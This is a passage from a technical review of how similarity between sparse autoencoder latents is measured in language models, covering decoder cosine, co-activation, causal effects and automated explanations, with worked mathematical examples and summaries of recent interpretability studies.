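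Comparing what the two latents added to each part of the image was even more reliable, with errors on at most 1.3% of pairs. This comparison accounts for direction, timing and strength, but not for the effect of later layers. One pair looked similar by this test, with a difference of 0.178 on the same scale as ε, but the later layers amplified that difference into an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used to select the pair.

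### Wedding latents

Latents can also have similar effects even when their decoder vectors have low cosine similarity. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) give a small example in an appendix to *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They measured effects by steering instead of ablation. For each latent, they added its decoder vector to the activation while the model wrote short passages, then ran the passages back through the model and recorded which latents fired more or less than in ordinary passages. This gave each latent a list of its effects on every latent in the dictionary.

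These lists also show that causing a latent to fire is different from resembling it. One latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which strengthened latents for those digits. A latent for "say" similarly strengthened a latent for "hello". Neither result means that the paired latents have similar effects, which would require their whole lists of effects to be alike.

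For the wedding example, Chalnev and colleagues used an SAE for the earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1. They started from a wedding latent, looked at latents with similar effects, and added those that they judged to belong to the group. They continued from each new member, then repeated the procedure with decoder cosine. The two searches produced these groups:

| Found by | Latents |
|---|---|
| Both searches | wedding, marriage, wife, husband, relationship |
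| Effects only | wedding invitation, bride and groom, ceremony, familial relationships, photography, venue, party, marriage act, romantic, in-laws, newly-wed |
| Decoder cosine only | parents, siblings |

The search by effects found 16 of the 18 latents, and the search by decoder cosine found seven. Chalnev and colleagues suggested that latents with similar effects may not have similar decoder vectors in an SAE. The example is consistent with this, but they picked the latents by hand with a wedding theme already in mind. They also don't report how many unrelated latents they rejected in each search, so the longer list doesn't show that effects are the more accurate measure.

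Their measure also favours latents that share a topic. If steering makes the model write about a wedding, latents for photographs and venues may fire because weddings involve both. Two latents that each lead the model to write about weddings would then have similar lists, even if they affect the next token differently. Measuring ablation effects on next-token logits would better distinguish such latents.

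Latents that fire on many tokens can also distort the comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the month latent most affected a latent that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Steering with "say" also changed that latent the most. A cosine between the two lists of effects would count this as similarity, though it may only reflect the disturbance that steering causes.

### One latent in many contexts

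The effect of a single latent can vary so much between contexts that it's misleading to speak of "its" effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method removes the same latent in many contexts and treats each change in the logits as a point. The shape of the resulting cloud of points shows whether the latent pushes the output in a consistent direction.

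They used three types of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents: a standard SAE (which they call ReLU), a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka SAE, whose training builds nested dictionaries of increasing size.

In each context, Hoang and colleagues first replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction â(x). They then ran the model with and without latent j in that reconstruction and took the difference:

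Δ_j(x) = F(â(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(â(x)).

This differs slightly from e_j(x), which starts from the original activation. Both versions subtract the same vector, but the later layers receive different inputs, so the effects may differ. Using the reconstruction for both runs keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from counting as part of the latent's effect.

The change to the activation always lies along d_j, and only its size varies. Attention, the later MLPs and the normalisation steps can make its effect on the logits differ between contexts. To study direction separately from size, Hoang and colleagues rescaled every effect to length one and computed the cosine between the effects in each pair of contexts. They used up to 64 contexts for each latent and required at least eight with a nonzero effect.

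They then checked for several shapes in a fixed order:

- A directed ray, in which the effects all point in roughly the same direction.
- An axis, in which they lie along one line but can point either way.
- A directional mixture, in which they form a few separate bundles.
- A low-dimensional subspace, in which they vary but only within a few dimensions.
- A low-dimensional residual, in which they share an average direction and vary around it within a few dimensions.

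A latent received the first label that fitted. If none did, Hoang and colleagues looked for weaker evidence of the same structures. If they found none, they called the effects unresolved or diffuse if they spread over many dimensions. Some latents had enough data but did not meet the conditions for any label. Their geometry is "undefined", which is not evidence that their effects are random.

The separate test for an axis is useful because a simple average can miss an axis that the effects share. Suppose ten effects lie exactly on one line, with five pointing each way. The average cosine between different effects is (20 − 25)/45, or −0.11, which is close to what ten unrelated effects might give.

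### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of latents, named after programming terms. Value-like latents are associated with fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like latents are associated with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is. These labels describe how the latents behaved in particular tasks and don't classify the whole dictionary.

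To find value-like latents, the researchers tested whether transferring part of the representation of Tokyo into a prompt about Paris made the model name Japan as the country without changing other facts about Paris. An automatic search for latents that allowed this kind of transfer selected 12,900 in the ReLU dictionary, 2,828 in the TopK dictionary and 3,654 in the Matryoshka dictionary. In each dictionary, between 40% and 59% of the selected latents had too few usable contexts, which left 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 respectively.

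The pointer-like latents came from four tasks: copying a word after a repeated sequence, finding the label for a set of words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because the model also needs to know the vocabulary. A latent qualified for a task if it fired on at least 90% of the examples, and did so consistently across different prompts. There were 239 selections across the four tasks and three SAEs, but some latents were selected for more than one task.

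Removing the pointer-like groups reduced the model's accuracy. With the TopK SAE, removing nine latents together cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The drop was smallest for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. These tests show that the groups have causal effects, but not that every latent in them does.

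The table gives the share of each label. The value-like columns include only latents with enough contexts, and the low-dimensional row combines subspaces, residuals and a few cases with weaker evidence of one dimension.

| Shape of the effects | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
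| Unresolved or diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Low-dimensional | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

A consistent direction was rare in every group. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data and three of the 239 pointer-like selections formed a directed ray. Value-like latents were much more likely to have low-dimensional effects, especially in the TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. For example, removing a latent connected with France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, so its effects would have some structure but more than one direction.

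The pointer-like result partly follows from how Hoang and colleagues chose the latents, since each had to fire on examples with many different answers. A latent that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different logits, so its effects could hardly all point in the same direction. The result is still evidence against expecting an interpretable latent to have a fixed effect, but it is weaker evidence that such variation is typical of the dictionary as a whole.

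The large undefined group also limits the comparison. Of the pointer-like selections, 159 had no established shape. Of the 80 that received some other label, 74 were unresolved or diffuse. All the results come from one layer of one model, and the prompts were highly structured. A latent with diffuse effects on the logits might also have simpler effects a few layers earlier.

### What an average can hide

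If a latent's effects vary by context, its similarity to another latent can vary too, but causal similarity reduces this variation to one number. For example, two latents have a causal similarity of 0 if their effects are equal in size, identical in half of the contexts and opposite in the other half. Two latents with perpendicular effects in every context also score 0, although they never affect the output in the same way.

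Large effects can hide many smaller ones, because a context counts a hundred times as much toward causal similarity when both latents' effects in it are ten times as large. If two latents have exactly opposite effects of size 1 in 99 contexts and identical effects of size 10 in one context, their causal similarity is (100 − 99)/(100 + 99), or about 0.005. Someone who saw only this number would conclude that the latents were unrelated, even though their effects are opposite in 99% of contexts.

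Two latents with diffuse effects can still have high causal similarity. For example, both could support whichever word the model should copy. Each would affect different logits from one prompt to the next, but their effects would change together, and their causal similarity could be 1. The shape of each latent's cloud doesn't show which effects come from the same prompt, so it can't reveal this similarity.

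The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose removing one latent lowers the logit of the word to be copied, while removing another lowers the logit of a different word in the same prompt. If every word appears equally often in both roles, the two average effects are identical and have a cosine of 1, even though the latents never affect the same word in the same prompt and their causal similarity is 0.

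Hoang and colleagues analysed latents one at a time, so their results don't show how often pairs behave in these ways. One can check a particular pair by computing the cosine between the two latents' effects in each context where both fire, then looking at the spread of the cosines and the sizes of the effects. If the cosines fall into distinct groups, it makes more sense to report causal similarity for each kind of context than to combine them.

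## How far the three numerical measures can disagree

Decoder cosine, co-activation and causal similarity are all cosines, and Suvorikova and colleagues use this to work out which combinations of values the three can have.

If two latents are both very similar to a third on one measure, they must also be similar to each other on that measure. For example, if both have a decoder cosine of 0.9 with the third, each is about 26° from it, so they are at most 52° apart and their own cosine is at least 0.62. The same holds for co-activation and causal similarity. But a high value on one measure guarantees nothing about the others without further assumptions about the model.

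### Direction and timing

Two latents can point in the same direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but point in perpendicular directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove, with an example of each, that both cases can occur even when the reconstruction has no error.

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. Suppose that every activation is a multiple z of one unit vector g. One latent fires at strength z when z is at most 2, and the other fires at strength z when z is above 2. Both have the decoder vector g, so whichever fires reconstructs z g exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0, as with the children of a clean split.

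Two latents that always fire together can have a decoder cosine of 0. Suppose every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are unit vectors at right angles. One latent has the decoder vector g₁, the other has g₂, and both fire at strength z. Their contributions add up to the activation, and their co-activation is 1.

A standard encoder couldn't produce the same-direction pair exactly, because max(0, u · a + c) can't rise until z reaches 2 and then drop to zero as z keeps growing. But if d_j and d_k are even slightly non-parallel, we can choose any strengths h_j and h_k, build the activation as h_j d_j + h_k d_k, and recover both strengths from it with a standard encoder. Any decoder cosine strictly between −1 and 1 can therefore occur with any co-activation from 0 to 1.

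### When the later layers are linear

Causal similarity has a simple relationship to the other measures if the rest of the model is linear. Suppose that the output is F(a) = J a plus a constant, where J is a fixed matrix. Removing latent j then changes the output by

e_j(x) = −h_j(x) J d_j.

The strength h_j(x) depends on the input, but the vector J d_j doesn't. This lets us separate them in the averages that define causal similarity:

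E[e_j · e_k] = E[h_j h_k] (J d_j · J d_k), and E[‖e_j‖²] = E[h_j²] ‖J d_j‖².

Dividing the first average by the square root of the product of the two latents' mean squared effects gives

s(j, k) = ρ(j, k) × cos(J d_j, J d_k),

provided that J doesn't send either decoder vector to zero. Causal similarity is co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the transformed decoder vectors. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, causal similarity can't be larger in size than co-activation. Two latents with a co-activation of 0.3 must have a causal similarity between −0.3 and 0.3, however similar their directions.

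Decoder cosine sets no such limit, because the formula contains only the angle after J has acted. The more unevenly J stretches the space, the more it can change an angle. If it stretches some directions κ times as much as others, two perpendicular decoder vectors can end up with a cosine as high as (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), which is 0.98 for κ = 10. If J erases some directions, perpendicular vectors can have identical effects. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example of a J whose output depends only on the sum of the amounts along perpendicular vectors d_j and d_k. The decoder cosine is 0, but the causal similarity equals the co-activation.

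### Similar vectors with opposite effects

Nearly parallel decoder vectors can have exactly opposite effects if J erases what they share. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and let

d_j = (u + εv)/√(1 + ε²) and d_k = (u − εv)/√(1 + ε²).

Suppose latents j and k have decoder vectors u + εv and u − εv, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²), which is 0.98 for ε = 0.1. If J erases u but not v, only the parts along v reach the output. These point in opposite directions, so the transformed vectors have cosine −1 and the causal similarity is −ρ(j, k). If the two latents always fire in proportion, removing one raises exactly the outputs that removing the other lowers. The earlier example of happy and sad latents is the case ε = 1, where the decoder cosine is 0. If J erased their shared emotion component, their effects on the output would be opposite.

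With ε = 0.1, the effects are also weak, each about a tenth of the effect that v itself would have at the same strength. Causal similarity doesn't show this weakness. The construction also needs J to remove nearly all of u. Suppose J leaves u and v at right angles but shrinks u to a fraction δ of the length it gives v. The transformed cosine is then (δ² − ε²)/(δ² + ε²), which for ε = 0.1 is negative only when δ is below 0.1.

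Real models erase some directions. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the activation's coordinates before each later layer and before the output, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect. But two latents would fit the construction only if most of what they share lay along that direction.

Absorption can also give opposite effects to two latents whose decoder vectors are not nearly parallel. Suvorikova and colleagues consider one dictionary with separate latents for a general and a specific feature, whose decoder vectors are perpendicular. Where both fire, the general latent is twice as strong. In a second dictionary, they are replaced on those inputs by a single latent with the decoder vector (d_specific + 2 d_general)/√5. This combined latent fires in proportion to the original specific latent, so their co-activation is 1, while their decoder cosine is 0.45. Suppose the output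 is one number, which the general feature raises by 1 per unit of strength and the specific feature lowers by 1. The combined latent raises the output because its general part outweighs its specific part. Its causal similarity with the specific latent is therefore −1, although the two match perfectly by co-activation.

### Four measures, four nearest neighbours

In a small example, every measure can choose a different nearest neighbour. Suppose that activations have three coordinates, the output has two, and there are four equally likely inputs. The matrix J has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the first output number is the sum of the first and third coordinates, and the second is a copy of the second coordinate. The dictionary has five latents:

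| Latent | Decoder vector d | Strength on the four inputs | J d |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| a | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0, 0, 2, 2 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | (0, 1) |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| t | (0, −1, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | (0, −1) |

Suppose also that an explainer has given q and t the same explanation, "references to names", and that the explanations of a, b and c each have a similarity of 0.3 with it. The similarities to q are then:

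| Latent | Explanation similarity | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Cosine after J | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | **0.71** |
| t | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Latent a points in nearly the same direction as q, but the two never fire on the same input, so their causal similarity is 0. Latent b fires exactly when q does, but it changes the other output number. Latent c is perpendicular to q in activation space, yet J maps both decoder vectors to (1, 0). The average product of their strengths is (2 × 2)/4 = 1, and their average squared strengths are 2 and 1, which gives a co-activation of 1/√2, or 0.71. The cosine after J is 1, so the causal similarity is also 0.71.

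Latent t has nothing in common with q except the wording of its explanation. We had to choose the explanation similarity values because the vectors, strengths and J don't determine them. If the explainer had given q's explanation to b instead of t, q's text neighbour would be b, and only the explanation similarity values would change. The factorisation and its bound therefore place no limit on explanation similarity.

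The five latents exactly reconstruct the four activations (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 0), (1.6, 1.2, 0) and (1.6, −0.8, 0), so reconstruction error doesn't explain any of the disagreement. These points don't all lie in one plane, so a standard encoder could also produce every strength in the table.

### When the later layers are not linear

In a language model, the matrix J is the Jacobian J(x), which depends on the input x and describes how the output responds to a very small change in the activation a(x). The product formula then fails, and causal similarity can exceed co-activation.

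Suvorikova and colleagues replace the old limit with one that gives more weight to inputs on which the latents have large effects. Let w_j(x) = ‖J(x) d_j‖ be the size of the effect of a small change along d_j. For small ablations, causal similarity can't be larger in size than

ρ_J(j, k) = E[w_j w_k h_j h_k] / √(E[w_j² h_j²] E[w_k² h_k²]).

For example, suppose two latents each fire on ten inputs at strength 1 and share only one of those inputs. Their co-activation is 0.1. If w is 10 for both latents on the shared input and 1 on their other inputs, ρ_J is 100/109, or about 0.92. If their effects also point in the same direction on the shared input, their causal similarity is about 0.92 too.

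Treating an average Jacobian as a fixed J can be misleading. If J(x) is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, the average is 0, even though J(x) is nonzero for every input. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares individual Jacobians with their average in four open language models, using prompts that range from news to Python code. The average could stretch its main directions by very different amounts than the individual Jacobians stretched theirs.

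Ostrow and colleagues also scored how consistently the model responds to a change along a given direction in different contexts. In all four models, responses were more consistent along the directions that the average Jacobian picks out than along random ones. A fixed J may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some latents and a poor one for others.

Large ablations cause a separate problem, because a Jacobian describes only small changes. Let E_j be the typical (root-mean-square) size of latent j's true effect, and let R_j be a limit on the typical error of the linear estimate. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the error in causal similarity is at most

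2R_j/E_j + 2R_k/E_k.

If R is 5% of the true effect for both latents, causal similarity is within 0.2 of the linear estimate. At 50%, the limit is 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so it provides no information. R_j depends on the curvature of F along the whole ablation path and on √E[h_j⁴], so a few very strong firings can make the limit useless.

The curvature at the starting point isn't enough to judge the error of a linear estimate. For example, suppose F(z) = z + Kz³ and an ablation moves z from 0 to −1. At 0 the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the linear estimate of the effect is −1 and seems reliable. The true effect is −1 − K. If K is −2, the true effect is +1, the opposite of the estimate.

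Errors of this kind are often large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an internal component took its value from another input. The paper compared these estimates with the true changes in 14 model-task combinations. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. The error came mainly from nonlinearity in the layers after the component. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

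Correcting for curvature helped in most cases, but on one task with Pythia-410M a single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the approximation. The main tests covered attention heads and neurons, so the errors for SAE latents may differ. Errors can also differ greatly between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for one robot-control model and 0.089 for another.

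### Possible is not the same as frequent

The constructions prove that the measures can disagree, but not that they often do. In a large dictionary, most pairs of latents are unrelated by any numerical measure. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the share of pairs whose decoder cosine is at least τ in absolute value is at most the mean squared cosine divided by τ². If 16,384 decoder vectors were spread as evenly as possible in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, at most 0.15% of pairs could have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, or about 24 partners per latent on average. Decoder vectors in real dictionaries are spread less evenly, so their limit is higher.

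The measures can appear to agree well over all pairs simply because most values are close to zero. Neighbourhoods depend on the few pairs with high values, where the measures disagree fairly often. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, about a fifth of the pairs with aligned decoders fired at largely separate positions. Most of the strong causal links that Droste and colleagues found in Pythia-160M were between features with low decoder cosines.

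Training can also make direction and co-activation agree. In the small autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on word records, the weights would have a total squared length of about 10,000 if each of 10,000 words had its own direction of length one, but only about 200 if 200 shared directions captured the correlations between words well enough. A penalty on large weights therefore favours similar directions for words that occur together.

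This tendency depends on how many dimensions the autoencoder has. As Prieto and colleagues increased the number, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped. The text stayed the same, so the words occurred together just as often.

Geometry can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the activation directions that encoded the map, and to 22.4% when they removed those directions. Nearby cities were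 close together in the activations because the task required their locations.

SAE training rules out some of the extreme combinations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies dictionaries that minimise the standard loss with an ideal encoder. For two latents j and k with a decoder cosine of c, his condition implies that, among the inputs on which j is silent, k must

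- reach at least (1 − c) times its overall average strength on some input, and
- be no stronger than (1 − c) times that average on some input.

If k fires only when j does, k is always zero when j is silent, so c must be 1. Perpendicular latents that always fire together therefore can't be a trained optimum, and neither can the pairs q–b and q–c in the example. Merging such latents, or letting one absorb part of the other, would lower the penalty. The pair q–a fails only because no input leaves both latents silent, so adding such an input would fix it. The training loss does allow the other extreme case of independence, latents with the same direction that never fire together, if both are sometimes silent.

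However, the condition is easy to meet. Two perpendicular latents could fire together almost all the time and still meet it if each fired alone, at or above its average strength, on just one input. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a pair is stable, and the proof doesn't cover the limits of real encoders.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs in an SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of web text used to train it, and found no violations. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that responds to islands and beaches on ordinary web text fired in code only inside nested indentation, where a broader latent for spaces was always active too.

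## Comparisons of explanation text with the other measures

The proofs about decoder cosine, co-activation and causal similarity don't extend to explanations, so only experiments can show how closely explanation text agrees with the other measures. Most experiments compare text with decoder cosine. Latents with nearly the same decoder vector usually get similar explanations, but an explanation is often too broad to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

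### Matching latents across training runs

The most detailed evidence of agreement comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of *Position*. They trained SAEs from different random seeds and asked whether the resulting dictionaries contain the same latents. To compare two dictionaries of N latents, they pair each latent i in one with a different latent σ(i) in the other and compute

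PW-MCC = (1/N) max_σ Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_σ(i))|.

This measure is the average absolute decoder cosine under the best possible pairing. It equals 1 when both dictionaries contain the same directions, in any order. Because of the absolute value, two opposite decoder vectors also count as a perfect match, even though they would shift the reconstruction in opposite directions.

For layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents per dictionary, Song and colleagues' score for agreement between seeds was 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for standard ones. For Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, it was 0.79 and 0.57. Paulo and Belrose had found much less agreement, and more in standard SAEs than in TopK ones. The results are hard to compare because Paulo and Belrose counted the latents that passed a threshold on both encoder and decoder, while Song and colleagues averaged decoder cosines and chose the settings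 that gave each design its highest score. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs also had many latents that rarely or never fired, which lowered the average.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. If two such SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, no activation can be built from k latents in two different ways, and the data include enough combinations of features, then the two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their vectors. The theorem requires k·C(N, k)² particular examples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from N. That is about 940,000 examples for 16 latents with three active at a time, and an astronomically large number for a real SAE. On artificial data with 16 features and only 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for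 standard SAEs.

Two SAE runs can both recover the true directions and still differ from each other. When Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the learned directions matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could represent the same feature with different vectors.

### Explanations of matched latents

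Song and colleagues tested whether matched latents in two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M also have similar explanations. They ran 100,000 texts from the Pile through the model and kept the ten segments that most strongly activated each latent. They gave GPT-4.1 these segments, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and had it write an explanation of each latent. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of the two explanations in each matched pair from 1 to 10.

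The researchers sorted the pairs into five bins by decoder cosine and averaged the ratings of 20 pairs from each bin:

| Decoder cosine (rounded) | Average rating of 20 pairs | Share of all matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

The rating rises with every bin, and the last step is by far the largest. The lowest bin is a rough baseline. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 16,384 random vectors would have an absolute cosine of about 0.14 with a given latent. Pairs in the lowest bin are no closer than this, which suggests that unrelated latents get a rating of about 2.

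In the top bin, the explanations of two latents that respond to "births" in Wikipedia category tags scored 10. In the lowest bin, GPT-4.1 gave a 2 to a pair with one latent for mathematical markup and one for opening braces in Go and Rust code. Scores in the fourth bin are more mixed. Two latents for the word "yellow" scored 9 there, although their decoder cosine was below 0.58. Another pair, with one latent for diseases, especially cancer, and one for important terms in scientific research, scored 5.

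### Other reasons for the agreement

The table is based on only 100 ratings. The top bin, with cosines from 0.58 to 1, contains 83% of the matched pairs, but only 20 of those pairs were rated. The results therefore can't show whether explanations are as similar for a pair with a cosine of 0.6 as for a pair with a cosine of 0.95.

GPT-4.1 both wrote and rated the explanations, so its habits could affect both the text and the ratings. All 50 explanations printed in the paper begin with "Activates on", and four mention angle brackets, which look much like the marks the pipeline placed around activating tokens. Repeating the comparison with a different judge model or an embedder would show whether the ratings depend on GPT-4.1.

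Firing frequency could also explain part of the trend. Matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.51 among the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 among the most frequent. If frequent latents are also easier to describe, their explanations would match better for that reason alone, because a vague or wrong explanation is unlikely to match its counterpart even if the latents themselves are alike. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose found that latents that appeared in more of their SAEs tended to have explanations that predicted their firing better.

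The most important alternative is that the text agrees with co-activation instead of with direction. GPT-4.1 explained both dictionaries from the same 100,000 texts. If two matched latents fire on the same tokens, the explainer receives almost the same ten segments for both, and the two explanations would probably be similar. The decoder vectors might then predict the text only because latents with matching vectors in separate dictionaries tend to fire together. Song and colleagues found that matched latents fire about equally often, but this doesn't show that they fire on the same tokens. Separating direction from co-activation would require pairs with a high decoder cosine and low co-activation, such as the latents for "the" and for possessives in Pythia-160M.

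The published paper is a little more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract reports a strong correlation with "semantic similarity", while the published abstract refers to the similarity of automatically generated explanations. Song and colleagues also call explanation similarity only a partial proxy for how useful latents are for steering a model or tracing its computations.

### Pairs within one dictionary

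Neighbourhoods usually consist of latents from the same dictionary, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Zhang and Wang, provides the broadest comparison for such latents. It reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and explanation similarity, which held up in several checks. The median for individual SAEs was 0.43, and the trend was the same when Zhang and Wang varied the length of the passages around each latent's strongest activation from 8 to 64 tokens. However, they used only about 700 pairs of latents per SAE on average, and even their smallest dictionaries, with about 4,000 latents, contain more than eight million pairs.

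Even with a correlation of 0.42, a latent's nearest neighbours by text and by decoder cosine could be almost entirely different. An example is a dictionary of 16,384 latents in which the two similarities, after rescaling, follow a joint normal distribution with this rank correlation. Each of the ten latents closest to a given latent by decoder cosine would have about a 3% chance of being among the ten closest by text. The two lists would share 0.3 latents on average, so most latents would have no neighbour on both lists. The lists would share half their latents only if the correlation were above 0.9.

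In real dictionaries, the two measures may agree more on the most similar pairs than this model's normal distribution implies, because near-duplicates could score highly on both. A correlation over a sample of pairs doesn't show whether this happens, because only a tiny fraction of all pairs join a feature to one of its ten closest neighbors.

For six latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Lin and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours by decoder cosine and measured how many tokens influence each one's activation. Neighbours tended to have similar counts. For the latent for the name Robert, its nearest neighbours by explanation text included latents influenced by far more tokens than the original. Decoder cosine may therefore preserve a property that explanations often omit, but six latents are too few to establish this for the whole dictionary.

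### Comparisons across layers and models

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues used explanations to measure how similar in meaning SAEs trained on different layers are. They found that SAEs on nearby layers of the residual stream were highly similar, as one would expect, since each layer only adds to the stream. In the same year, Balcells and colleagues found their chain of GPT-2 latents for panic and fear, which matched across layers by activation. Suvorikova and colleagues describe other work that pairs latents across layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and studies that compare the representation spaces of whole models.

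Broad explanations can make layers look more alike than they are. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" described 101 latents at 18 places in the two models. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appeared in at least two layers.

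McCann argues that latents in different layers can't be the same feature, because each SAE belongs to one layer. This seems too strong, since a model can carry the same information forward through several layers, as the panic latents in GPT-2 suggest. But a shared label is weak evidence that this has happened, because two layers that detected plural nouns separately could also get the same label. The labels in this collection probably overlap more than usual, because most of the common ones concern singular and plural nouns or verbs.

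Decoder vectors from different models can't be compared without a way to align the two spaces, but explanation text and co-activation can still be used. If both models read the same passages, one can line up their tokens and compute co-activation between a latent in one and a latent in the other. This would be a useful check on matches made by text. Two latents labelled "legal citations" should fire on many of the same passages, and if they don't, at least one label is too broad or wrong.

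### Telling a latent from its neighbours

In July 2024, EleutherAI tested whether explanations distinguish a latent from others with similar decoder vectors, which is harder than its usual "detection" test. The usual test gives a language model an explanation and a mix of passages, and asks it to pick out those that activate the latent. The other passages come from random text, so even a vague explanation can score well. In the neighbour version, the other passages are ones that most strongly activate the ten latents with the nearest decoder vectors.

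With random passages, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages) was above 80%. It fell to roughly chance with passages from neighbours, and rose again when EleutherAI took the passages from more distant neighbours. The explanations therefore contained enough information to identify the latent's general area but not the latent itself.

EleutherAI didn't remove neighbours' passages that also activated the latent under test. When the scorer correctly accepts such a passage, the test counts it as a mistake. But this problem alone is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Suppose that the scorer is right 80% of the time and that a share c of the neighbours' passages really do activate the latent. The measured accuracy would be

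0.5 × [0.8 + 0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c] = 0.8 − 0.3c,

which reaches 0.5 only if every one of those passages activates the latent. Unless the neighbours almost always fired in the same passages, the explanations themselves must have been too broad.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looked for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a latent but don't activate it, instead of using neighbouring latents. For example, a sentence about a bus stop would expose too broad an explanation of EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". They found that explanations tend to be too broad and often describe only one of several things a latent responds to. They improved the explanations by splitting them into structured components and revising them step by step.

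The later *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents that researchers had selected as signs of reasoning. According to Lin and colleagues, it inserted words associated with a latent into other text to see whether they would activate it, and paraphrased activating text to see whether the latent would stay active. Many of the latents responded to particular words instead of the reasoning.

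Similar sentences and neighbouring latents test different things. An explanation can reject every misleading sentence and still fit a dozen other latents that fire on the same kind of text. McCann proposes a score for this second problem. For latent j, one takes the K latents with the highest Jaccard overlap. For each such neighbour g, one samples passages t⁺ that activate j but not g, and passages t⁻ that activate g but not j. A judge reads j's explanation and estimates the probability p that each passage activates the latent. The score is

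S(j) = (1/K) Σ_g P[p(t⁺) > p(t⁻)],

where P is the share of passage pairs for which the inequality holds. A score of 1 means that the explanation always favours the right passage. A score near 0.5 means that it fits the neighbours about as well as the latent itself.

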